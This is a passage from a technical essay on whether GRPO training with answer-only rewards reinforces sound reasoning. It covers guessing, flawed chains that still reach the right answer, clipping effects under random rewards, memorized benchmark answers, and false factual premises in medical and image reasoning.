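where $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the probability of getting it in some other way, such as guessing. This is the formula for μ with α set to 1 and β equal to $p_g$.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If the model reasons its way to the answer in 5% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, 17% of its right answers come from reasoning. By the theorem's algebra, guesses then have an average advantage of −0.08 and reasoned answers +1.57, so GRPO still makes guessing less likely, but very slowly. Wang and colleagues argue instead that GRPO teaches the model to guess in this case.

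Guessing is less of a problem when the answer isn't multiple choice. Wang and colleagues classed 55.95% of the problems in MATH-7.5K, a common training set, as having answers from a limited range, but random guessing rarely works on most of them. When the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, as it is for about a quarter of the problems, a random guess is right 4.76% of the time. For larger numbers, up to 100 in size, it is right 0.50% of the time.

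So β can approach 1 only if flawed reasoning is systematically related to the right answer. There is some evidence that this happens. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that answer-only GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard set of logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, while the soundness of its reasoning stayed low. If fewer than half of the reasoning chains were sound, the flawed ones must have reached the right answer at least 82% of the time.

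### How α can fall below β

α can fall well below 1 only if something often keeps sound chains from being rewarded. Two constructed cases show how this could reverse the direction of training.

The first is a length limit. Suppose a model has a careful, sound method and a flawed shortcut. The careful chains check the derivation before stating the answer, but 70% of them hit the limit during the check and get no reward. The other 30% all give the correct answer, so α = 0.3. The shortcut always fits within the limit and is right half the time, so β = 0.5. With $p_c$ = 0.2, sound chains have an average advantage of −0.32 and flawed ones +0.08, so GRPO will steer the model towards the shortcut. If the developer raises the limit so that every careful chain can finish, α becomes 1 and the average advantage changes to +0.82 for sound chains and −0.20 for flawed ones.

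In the other case, the answer key contains the same mistake that the model tends to make. For example, a car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends longer at the lower speed, but many people average the two speeds and get 50. If the key has 50, every chain that correctly reaches 48 gets zero reward, so α = 0. If 70% of the flawed chains average the speeds and $p_c$ is again 0.2, sound chains get an advantage of −1.13 and flawed chains get +0.28 on average.

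A random typo in the key would do much less harm. If the key had 84, probably no response would match it, so all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. The damage comes from errors that the key and the model share. Rad and colleagues warn that labels written by language models can contain systematic biases as well as random noise, so shared errors are more likely when a model writes the key.

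A strict reading of Wen and colleagues' definition would exclude the speed example. If the "ground truth" is whatever the answer key contains, no accurate chain leads to it, so the question has no sound chains and the theorem doesn't apply. The example is then not a counterexample to the theorem, but the developer's model still learns to average speeds.

The Logic Prior has to hold for each question separately because GRPO compares responses only within a question. A dataset with an average α of 0.9 and an average β of 0.3 can still include questions where the assumption fails.

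### Groups of eight or sixteen

The proof assumes a large group, but developers often sample only 8 or 16 responses per question. If the responses are independent, the theorem's signs still hold for any group of two or more.

To see why, let $a_+$ be the average advantage of a right answer and $a_-$ that of a wrong answer, for groups of a given size. A chain affects its advantage only through the reward, so sound chains average $\alpha a_+ + (1-\alpha)a_-$. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so $\mu a_+ + (1-\mu)a_- = 0$. Subtracting this from the average for sound chains gives

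$$(\alpha - \mu)(a_+ - a_-)$$

Right answers have a higher average advantage than wrong ones, so the expected advantage of a sound chain has the same sign as α − μ, as in the large-group proof. The same argument applies to flawed chains, with β in place of α.

Group size does affect how strong the push is. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated what fraction of the large-group update a small group delivers on average. A group of 8 delivers 93% on a question that the model gets right half the time, but only 54% on one that it gets right 5% of the time. The same fraction scales the theorem's averages. In the example with μ = 0.42, the fraction is 92%, so the averages become +0.90 and −0.22 instead of +0.97 and −0.24.

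Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, proved that right answers to very hard questions get too little credit in small groups, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With a 5% success rate, the large-group formula gives a right answer an advantage of +4.36, but the largest possible in a group of 8 is +2.65. The shortfall is largest on hard questions, so if sound chains are also rare on those questions, GRPO under-rewards them most where they are rare. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong provide no training signal, and Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of 8 on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

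Small groups also make individual updates less reliable. With $p_c$ = 0.2, about 17% of groups of 8 contain no sound chain, compared with 3% of groups of 16. Any right answers in such groups are flawed positives and receive all of the upward push.

### From a positive average to a rising $p_c$

The proof does not establish the claim that $p_c$ rises monotonically. Wen and colleagues show that sound chains have a positive average advantage, then argue that the update on average makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Whether it does depends on how the model's parameters link one response to another.

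Rad and colleagues worked it out for the simplest case, a single question with one adjustable number that sets the odds of a good solution against a bad one. In the notation used here, their result is

$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{\alpha - \beta}{\sigma}\,\big[p_c(1 - p_c)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. In this model, $p_c$ does rise whenever α is greater than β. They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy improved when J was positive and declined when it was negative.

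The formula also implies that $p_c$ rises slowly when sound chains are rare. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, it grows about 240 times more slowly at $p_c = 0.01$ than at $p_c = 0.2$. Each sound chain gets a larger advantage when such chains are rare, but the model writes too few of them to make up the difference.

Even for one question, the result can fail if the probabilities of the chains within a class don't change together. Suppose all 24 flawed positives in the example are the same stock solution, while the sound chains are all worded differently. If the model could adjust the probability of each complete response separately, the stock solution's probability would rise so quickly that $p_c$ would fall at first, even though α is still 0.9 and β still 0.3. A real model adjusts similar chains together, which should reduce the problem, but the theorem doesn't address how much.

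The bigger objection is that all questions share the same parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for how training on response $y$ to question $x$ changes the probability of response $y'$ to another question $x'$. For a small learning rate,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,K\,A(x, y)$$

Here $A(x, y)$ is the advantage of the response used for training, and $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. $K$ measures whether parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. If $K$ is negative, rewarding a sound chain for one question makes a sound chain for the other question less likely. Wen and colleagues' theorem treats each question in isolation, so it leaves out these effects.

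They can be large. Nguyen, La and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and found that correct solutions the original model had produced became less likely as training went on. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but after about 300 steps the trained model solved fewer problems than the original model when given 256 attempts per problem. These measurements don't directly refute the theorem, because the researchers checked only answers, not reasoning chains, and the model could have replaced its old solutions with better ones. But they make it hard to assume that $p_c$ rises on every question at once.

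*ReSI-Math* (2026) gives a smaller and clearer example. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on one question raised its score on that question from 11 to 16 out of 16. On a family of related problems that the model had already mastered, its score fell from 64 to 23 out of 64.

Which questions the model gets worse at may depend on the training mix. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* with the same lead author, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Long training on hard problems alone could make the model lose its ability to solve easy ones.

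Sharing parameters can also help, since a method learned on one question may work on others. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proved a result of this kind by following the parameters of a very small model throughout training. The model saw two separate chains of linked points and had to name the last point of the chain containing a given starting point. It received a reward only for the final answer, and could have earned nearly full reward by wandering back and forth until it reached the end. Training instead led it to follow the links one by one, which also worked on longer problems than it had trained on.

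The proof required enough training problems that started near the end of the chain. Without them, the model learned almost nothing even after a time exponential in the chain's length. Wen and colleagues' theorem has no such condition, but it covers only one update on one question and, as they acknowledge, does not guarantee generalization. Although the setting is much simpler than a real language model, the result suggests that whether answer-only reward produces sound reasoning depends on the mix of questions as well as on α and β.

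### Does the gap widen?

Wen and colleagues also expect the gap between α and β to grow during training. They argue that α will increase as reasoning improves across many questions, and β will decrease as the model loses its biases, false beliefs and spurious correlations. With a wider gap, the model would learn sound reasoning faster, and α − β might approach 1 as $p_c$ approaches 1. In the ideal case, with α = 1 and β = 0, checking the answer would be as good as checking the chain.

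The paper doesn't prove any of this. Its theorem takes α and β as given for one update and has no equation for how they change. There is also reason to expect β to rise, because among flawed chains, answer-only reward favours the ones that reach the right answer.

Evidence from programming also gives some reason for doubt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs on three families of models, using test suites that accepted some incorrect programs but were still informative overall. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that incorrect programs should eventually die out under such a checker. In one family, the share of incorrect programs that passed the tests drifted down. In the other two it stayed flat, even when training ran twice as long. The share might still have fallen later, but these runs showed no sign of the acceleration that Wen and colleagues expect.

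### The failure that Wen and colleagues describe

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the Logic Prior may not always hold. They write that base models may retain biases and "possibly fatal knowledge errors" from pretraining, and that some chains of thought containing them will still end in the right answer. GRPO could then reinforce the errors along with the answers. In the June 2025 version, they suggested that correcting this might require human feedback or guidance from another model's solutions.

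They suspect that such chains caused the best-known defects of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, hard-to-read reasoning and mixed languages. This is a weak example of the problem. A chain that switches between English and Chinese can be sound, and an answer-only reward does not penalize mixing languages. R1-Zero could have developed both defects even with α = 1 and β = 0.

Knowledge errors are a better example, because they can make β high on particular questions. A model that has learned a false claim may use it in nearly every chain it writes on a topic. If the claim usually leads to the right answer anyway, GRPO has few failures to correct it with.

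## How pretraining lets a bad chain reach the right answer

GRPO is least able to favour sound reasoning on questions where flawed chains usually reach the right answer, because β is then close to α. Pretraining can cause this if the model has memorized the answer, if the question has only a few possible answers, or if the model is biased towards an answer or method that happens to work.

### Recalling the answer

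If the pretraining text contained a question together with its answer, the model may be able to write the answer even when its derivation has failed. Suppose a fifth of the chains are sound and always succeed, while flawed chains succeed 10% of the time. Under the theorem, sound chains get an average advantage of +1.60 and flawed ones get −0.40. Now suppose the model has memorized the answer and writes it at the end of 60% of its flawed chains. The other flawed chains still succeed 10% of the time, so β rises from 0.10 to 0.64. The average advantages shrink to +0.64 for sound chains and −0.16 for flawed ones.

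Mang and colleagues tested for this kind of recall because their 4B model often produced Miracle Steps, in which the right expression follows steps that don't lead to it. They made the model answer without reasoning and used beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, to list its top 64 answers. The list contained the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps and 63% for problems with other types of flawed positive.

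These rates are well above chance, since 64 random picks from the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem would include the right one 6.4% of the time. But they don't measure β, because the model might hardly ever write an answer that ranks fortieth on its list.

Mang and colleagues considered three other explanations:

- The problems might be easy enough to solve without written reasoning. But on competition problems, the model succeeded in fewer than 20% of single attempts even when it could reason.
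- The model might be guessing from a small set of answers. But OlympiadBench answers include expressions such as 2¹⁰⁰⁹ and 2n − 2, and the recall rate there was similar to the rates on the other benchmarks.
- The model might be using cues in the question to make a rough estimate. Mang and colleagues printed some of the candidates for three AIME questions. The candidates covered a wide range that differed from question to question, which they took as a sign of stored knowledge about each problem.

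The printed candidates fit the rough-estimate explanation better than Mang and colleagues suggest. One question asks for the product of two sides of a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13, and the answer is 468. Twelve of the 13 candidates printed for it are multiples of 13. Only 76 positive multiples of 13 are below 1,000, so a model that just multiplied 13 by plausible whole numbers would often have 468 among its 64 candidates. Another question is about a game with up to 2,024 tokens, and its candidates include 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024. The model seems to have built many of these candidates from numbers in the questions.

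Mang and colleagues conclude that memorization probably contributes significantly to Miracle Steps, but they acknowledge that the link is "correlational rather than causal". GRPO reinforces a correct answer in the same way whether the model remembered it or estimated it.

There is more direct evidence that some models have memorized test questions, a problem known as contamination. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.60% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed only 3.80%. A model is very unlikely to do this so often unless it was trained on the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B. The model that Mang and colleagues probed is also from the Qwen3 family,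 so it may well have memorized some of its test questions too.

### Few answers to choose from

A multiple-choice question gives flawed reasoning a good chance of success. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separate sound from flawed chains in the same way as Wen and colleagues' theorem, and give a formula for what is here called β:

$$\beta = (1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

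Here $n$ is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing, from 0 to 1. The remaining weight goes to systematic preference, and $s$ is the probability that this preference leads to the right option despite flawed reasoning. $s$ is high when the wrong options, called distractors, are easy to rule out, and low when they match common mistakes.

| Case | β with four options | β with ten options |
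|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing (λ = 1) | 25% | 10% |
| Half guessing, weak distractors (λ = 0.5, s = 0.8) | 52.5% | 45% |
| Half guessing, strong distractors (λ = 0.5, s = 0.2) | 22.5% | 15% |

In these examples, going from four options to ten lowers β by at most 15 percentage points. Better distractors lower it by 30 points, and four options with strong distractors give a lower β than ten with weak ones. Strong distractors can bring β below the rate for random guessing, because flawed reasoning then leads to a particular wrong option. Adding options would usually change $s$ as well, so the two effects are harder to separate in practice than in the formula.

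Guo and colleagues tested both factors with GRPO on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and drawing distractors at random. Models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and worse as the difference grew, so training on more options did not always help.

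The researchers then cut the training questions to two options and varied the strength of the remaining distractor. To measure strength, they sampled answers from a model and counted how often it chose each distractor when it was wrong. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on ten-option questions.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
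| Right answer and random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Right answer and strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

The weakest distractors did clear damage. With them, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and their responses got shorter, which suggests that they skipped much of the reasoning. The strongest distractors were only slightly better than random ones. Guo and colleagues argue that good distractors make even two-option questions useful for training, but ten options still worked better, probably partly because they matched the format of the test.

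They also measured how often a response earned its reward through flawed reasoning, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as a judge and people to check its verdicts. The rate fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. On a set of medical questions, it fell from 26.0% to 11.0% after a model repeatedly replaced the weakest distractors with stronger ones. These rates are shares of all responses, or $(1 - p_c)\beta$ in the theorem's notation, so either a lower β or a larger share of sound chains could have reduced them.

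Multiple choice can also lower α. Wang and colleagues show responses in which a model trained with GRPO derives the right result and then picks the wrong letter. Generated distractors can cause a similar problem. For 222 of 5,000 medical questions, the model that Guo and colleagues used wrote at least one distractor that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer was vitamin B1. A check caught these cases, but without it a sound chain could have led to the synonym and earned no reward.

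Some developers avoid these problems by discarding multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open ones. Even then, some answers are more common than others. Wang and colleagues found that answering "2" to every problem in MATH-7.5K would be right 2.69% of the time. They also give a score of 20.6% for picking at random from the ten most common answers, but this seems to be the share of problems with one of those answers. A random pick would be right only about 2% of the time.

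### Gains from random rewards

A model can also start training with a strong preference for one method. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no way to run code. It then predicted the code's output. In one example, it wrote a program to find the distance between two points, predicted an output of 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the distance was 3√13.

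No program produced that number, so a strict reader could call the chain flawed even though the formula and the answer are right. The habit was still useful. The model was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but 28.0% is the one that fits the model's overall score of 49.4%.)

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO using five different rewards. The random reward gave each response a 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. For the wrong-answer reward, they chose questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

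| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is surprising because they carry no information. Sound and flawed chains both receive a reward half the time, so the theorem doesn't predict that either will become more common.

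With random rewards, however, the share of the model's responses containing code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the performance gain came from questions on which the model switched from words to code. Shao and colleagues also increased code use without any training by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

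Code explained only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But when they added the same condition to the wrong-answer reward, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before. They suggest that training also made other useful habits more common, such as avoiding repetition.

### How clipping can amplify a habit

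Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that removes any gain in the training objective from moving a token's probability past a set limit on one batch of responses. Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently, so it can change the model even when the rewards are random.

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and the software uses the batch for several updates in a row. After the first update, the probabilities have already moved. Let $w$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it.
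2. Each token contributes the following to the quantity that GRPO tries to increase, where $A$ is the response's advantage:

$$\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces a $w$ outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the update stops raising a token's probability once $w$ is above 1.2 if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once $w$ is below 0.8 if the advantage is negative.

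3. If rewards are random, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while $w$ stays within the limits. Above the upper limit, only downward pushes remain. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes remain.
4. The size of a push is proportional to $w$. Downward pushes above the upper limit therefore have a weight of more than 1.2, while upward pushes below the lower limit have a weight of less than 0.8. If tokens cross the two limits about equally often, those that cross them lose probability on balance.
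5. Rare tokens cross the limits much more easily. A token with a probability of 10% reaches them at 8% and 12%. A token with a probability of 90% would have to fall to 72% to reach the lower limit, and it can never reach the upper one, which would be 108%.
6. Rare tokens therefore tend to lose probability, and common tokens gain it.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) describes the same tendency in terms of entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. The upper clipping limit reduces entropy and the lower one raises it, but with standard settings the upper limit has the larger effect, so outputs become less varied even when rewards are purely random.

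Making a model's common behaviour more frequent improves accuracy only if that behaviour is more accurate than the alternatives. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reasoning in code was more common and more accurate than reasoning in plain language. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) likewise found that clipping under spurious rewards makes outputs more deterministic, but that reducing entropy alone is not enough to improve performance.

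To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched it off, or changed either of two batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update, which keeps $w$ at 1. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but gave no reliable gain in 650 steps without it, when accuracy could rise or fall depending on the random seed. In a separate comparison on the same model, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance unchanged under RLOO and REBEL, two methods that don't use heuristics such as clipping.

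These experiments make clipping a plausible cause, but researchers still disagree. Gupta and Joshi describe a competing account in which the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal and the gains depend on how strong the model already is. They consider the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### Models that did not respond

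Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. Llama3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with spurious rewards, including the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for right answers.

The models' habits before training explain some of this. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B didn't write code, so training had no such habit to amplify. A version of OLMo2-7B already fine-tuned on example responses wrote code in 98.0% of its answers. Only 21.0% of those answers were right, compared with 40.0% of its plain-language answers, so writing more code would make that model less accurate.

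Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain from random rewards may be much smaller than 21.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. According to Graphcore's summary of that paper, the model's starting score was 49.4% in the paper but 64.3% in other evaluations. Measured from 64.3%, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points and right-answer rewards 14.2. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from correcting for a bad prompt.

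### Contamination and the perplexity paradox

Memorized test questions could also explain some of the gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorized many MATH-500 answers but doesn't always produce them, training might raise its score by making it produce them more often.

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of this using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. They tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 150 steps of training that rewarded wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the right answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. They call this the perplexity paradox and take it as a sign that the model was retrieving answers instead of working them out by reasoning.

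The pattern did not appear on LiveMathBench, a benchmark assumed to be free of contamination, where both measures stayed high. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures rose. These results support the memorization explanation, but answer perplexity could also have fallen because the model got better at solving the problems.

To find where in the model retrieval might happen, Yan and colleagues collected "leaked" questions, which the model got wrong before the spurious training and right afterwards. They then restored part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before that training. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, another benchmark they considered contaminated. On LiveMathBench it stayed at 70%.

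These layers seem to matter more on the contaminated benchmarks, but the leaked questions are an imperfect sample of memorized ones. In this experiment, the model without spurious training already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, which it was supposed to have gotten wrong. Some may have counted as leaked only because the model happened to miss them on its first attempt.

In another test, Yan and colleagues weakened selected neurons in layer 19, but only when a detector judged that a question was likely to trigger retrieval. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector flagged none of the 30 questions from AIME 2025 or the 100 from LiveMathBench. The unchanged scores on those two benchmarks show that the detector is selective. But the neurons were never weakened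 there, so the scores don't show how weakening them would affect ordinary reasoning. Most of the 128 answers stayed right, so the test links only a minority of the gains to these neurons.

Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which also changes the answers. But it stopped using code when they told the problem as a different story. This suggests the model had learned a method and associated it with a familiar style of question. Yan and colleagues also limit their claim about the retrieval mechanism to Qwen models.

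### When the answer check is correct

None of the random-reward results show that an accurate answer check favours flawed reasoning. Random rewards go to sound and flawed chains at the same rate by design, which happens with an accurate check only if α equals β.

With right-answer rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B again wrote more code at first, but unlike in the other runs, it then gradually used less as its reasoning in plain language became more accurate. Right-answer rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

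The wrong-answer reward is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Like the answer key with the wrong average speed, it gives sound chains no reward, so GRPO should favour flawed ones. Yet the model's accuracy on other questions rose by 24.1 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly correct reasoning, and that it also trained the model to give its answer in a form the checker could read. In either case, the benefit came from habits that carried over to other questions, and the theorem does not cover this because it considers one question at a time.

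Habits can carry over in the same way when the check is correct. When β is close to α, sound chains have only a slight edge under the theorem, so clipping and the effects of training on other questions could matter more than the difference between α and β.

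## Factual errors that leave the answer intact

A model can also reach the right answer by reasoning correctly from a false premise. Suppose a question asks which vitamin doctors give newborns to prevent bleeding. The model writes that the body needs vitamin K to make platelets, that newborns have very little vitamin K, and that they may therefore bleed unless they get more. The conclusion follows and the answer is right, but the first premise is false. The liver needs vitamin K to make proteins called clotting factors, but the body can make platelets without it.

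Ding and colleagues define a flawed positive by its logically invalid steps, so on a strict reading this chain would not be one. The chain does count as flawed in Wen and colleagues' theorem, because they require a sound chain to be accurate.

A false premise is also harder to catch than an invalid step, because checking the logic won't expose it and a chain judge that learned the same falsehood will probably miss it.

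### Three ways the answer survives

Sometimes the answer doesn't depend on the false fact. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models that read images, includes a question about which of two pairs of magnets has the stronger force between them. The model wrote that the magnets in Pair 1 attract because a north pole faces a south pole, but the picture shows two south poles facing each other, so they repel. The model then correctly chose Pair 2 because it contains a larger magnet. The strength of a force doesn't depend on whether it pulls or pushes. This model misread the picture and had no false belief about magnetism, but a model that believed like poles attract would also have got the question right.

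Two errors can also cancel out. Asked how many years passed between the sinking of the Titanic and the first Moon landing, a model might use 1911 and 1968 instead of 1912 and 1969. Both dates are a year early, so the subtraction still gives 57. Lu and colleagues give a visual example in which a model counting horses in a field missed one on the far left but counted a nonexistent one partly hidden behind a fence, so its answer of four was still correct.

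In the vitamin K example, the false fact and the true one lead to the same answer. This is probably the most troublesome case for training, because the model relies on the false belief and gets the right answer every time the question comes up. Multiple-choice questions make this case more likely, since a false belief only has to favour the right option over a few others.

### When the reward can correct a false belief

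GRPO compares responses to the same question, so it can discourage a belief only if some responses don't use it and earn more reward. On the newborn question, a chain about platelets and a chain about clotting factors both reach the answer vitamin K and earn 1, so the reward can't distinguish them.

The false belief can be corrected only through other questions on which it gives a wrong answer, such as which blood test would be abnormal in a baby with vitamin K deficiency. The belief implies a low platelet count, but the platelet count is normal and the blood takes too long to clot.

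Suppose the training set has ten questions about vitamin K, and the belief leads to the right answer on nine of them. Because advantages are relative, whether the nine rewards outweigh the one failure depends on what the model writes when it doesn't use the belief. In the table, 80% of the responses to every question rely on the belief. On the tenth question, these responses are always wrong, while the other 20% are right as often as on the other nine. The totals are sums of the average advantages on all ten questions, calculated with the theorem's formulas.

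| What the other 20% do | Belief right on the nine | Others right | Total for the belief | Total for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the true fact, equally reliably | 90% | 90% | −0.47 | +1.87 |
| Use the true fact, but slip more often | 95% | 85% | +0.25 | −1.01 |
| Guess among four options | 90% | 25% | +2.55 | −10.20 |

In the first row, both kinds of chain succeed equally often on the nine questions, so only the tenth has an effect, and training moves the model away from the belief. In the second row, the true explanation is longer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. This small disadvantage across the nine questions outweighs the effect of the tenth, so training strengthens the belief.

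The last row is probably the most realistic for a gap in knowledge, since a model with a false belief may never have learned the true fact. In that case it could only guess instead, and the false belief is much better than guessing.

If every response relies on the belief, the total is zero. On the tenth question all the answers are wrong, so the model learns nothing from its mistake. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, prove more generally that a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no gradient to move it away from that answer. A counterexample in the training set therefore helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer.

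Adding up advantages assumes that all ten questions influence the belief equally. Questions do appear to influence one another strongly. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured gradients on mathematics problems and found that less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from other questions in the batch.

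Errors therefore do lasting damage when they push in the same direction across many questions. Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of the rewards and compared the resulting update with the one from correct labels. When the errors were random, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average (a cosine of about 1). When the errors followed a shared rule, rewarding the shortest wrong responses and rejecting the longest right ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 31% of the rewards corrupted by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

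Wilson and colleagues expect widely shared misconceptions to cause this kind of problem, but didn't test any. If flawed positives behave like their corrupted rewards, a false belief about one obscure drug would have little lasting effect, while one that affects hundreds of questions could persist.

### Evidence from medical training

*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter medical model, first on worked examples and then with GRPO. The GRPO stage used only multiple-choice questions, drawn from a random tenth of about 320,000 biomedical instructions. A correct option earned 1 point, and the other reward terms covered format, length and repetition but did not check whether the medical content was accurate.

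*Gazal-R1* reports that complex medical questions often had guessable answers, and that the model could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually false reasoning. It does not count how often this happened, at the start of training or later, and its figure of up to 51% for wrongly validated responses comes from other research. The paper is therefore a first-hand report that the problem exists, but its claim that the model learned to answer this way is an inference.

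The benchmark scores don't settle the question either. GRPO raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and from 77.6% to 79.6% on PubMedQA. On MedMCQA, which mostly tests factual recall, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.9%. Adly and colleagues attribute the drop to a preference for long explanations, but a change of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect. It uses GPT-4o to split medical reasoning chains into steps, extract the factual claim in each step and check it against textbooks. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with the textbooks. Reinforcement learning raised the index from 49.7 to 60.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 63.4 to 64.2 when the model had first been fine-tuned on worked examples.

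These results count against the simple claim that training on outcomes makes a model less factually accurate. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning removes false or irrelevant knowledge from the reasoning chains, as expected when false facts lead to enough wrong answers.

The results on one benchmark, PubMedQA, went the other way. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4%, while its Knowledge Index fell from 59.7 to 55.0. We would expect this pattern if training reinforced useful falsehoods. But PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, and textbooks may be a poor standard for those. The index also averages over right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from it whether false statements behind right answers became more common.

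Training the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, known as distillation, lowered its index from 56.5 to 54.3 and its accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5%. Since accuracy also fell, the training seems to have failed generally.

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) measured procedure instead of facts. In its system, a main model consults other models, called agents, about a case. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone slightly lowered the accuracy of its calls to agents, from 0.105 to 0.082. Adding a reward for the right calls raised it to 0.455. A model can evidently learn to give better answers without learning to consult the right sources, though this doesn't show whether its beliefs changed.

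### Counting flawed positives in image questions

Lu and colleagues counted flawed positives, which are responses that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 29,000 questions, with eight responses to each. A larger model read every response alongside a full reference solution and rejected those with bad reasoning, even if the answer was right. Of roughly 230,000 responses, 20,600 were flawed positives, which is 8.9% of all responses and about 15% of those with right answers.

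Those responses earned no reward in this run, so the count measures how many of them an answer-only reward would have reinforced, but not how that would have changed the model. The count also includes all kinds of flaw, including faulty logic.

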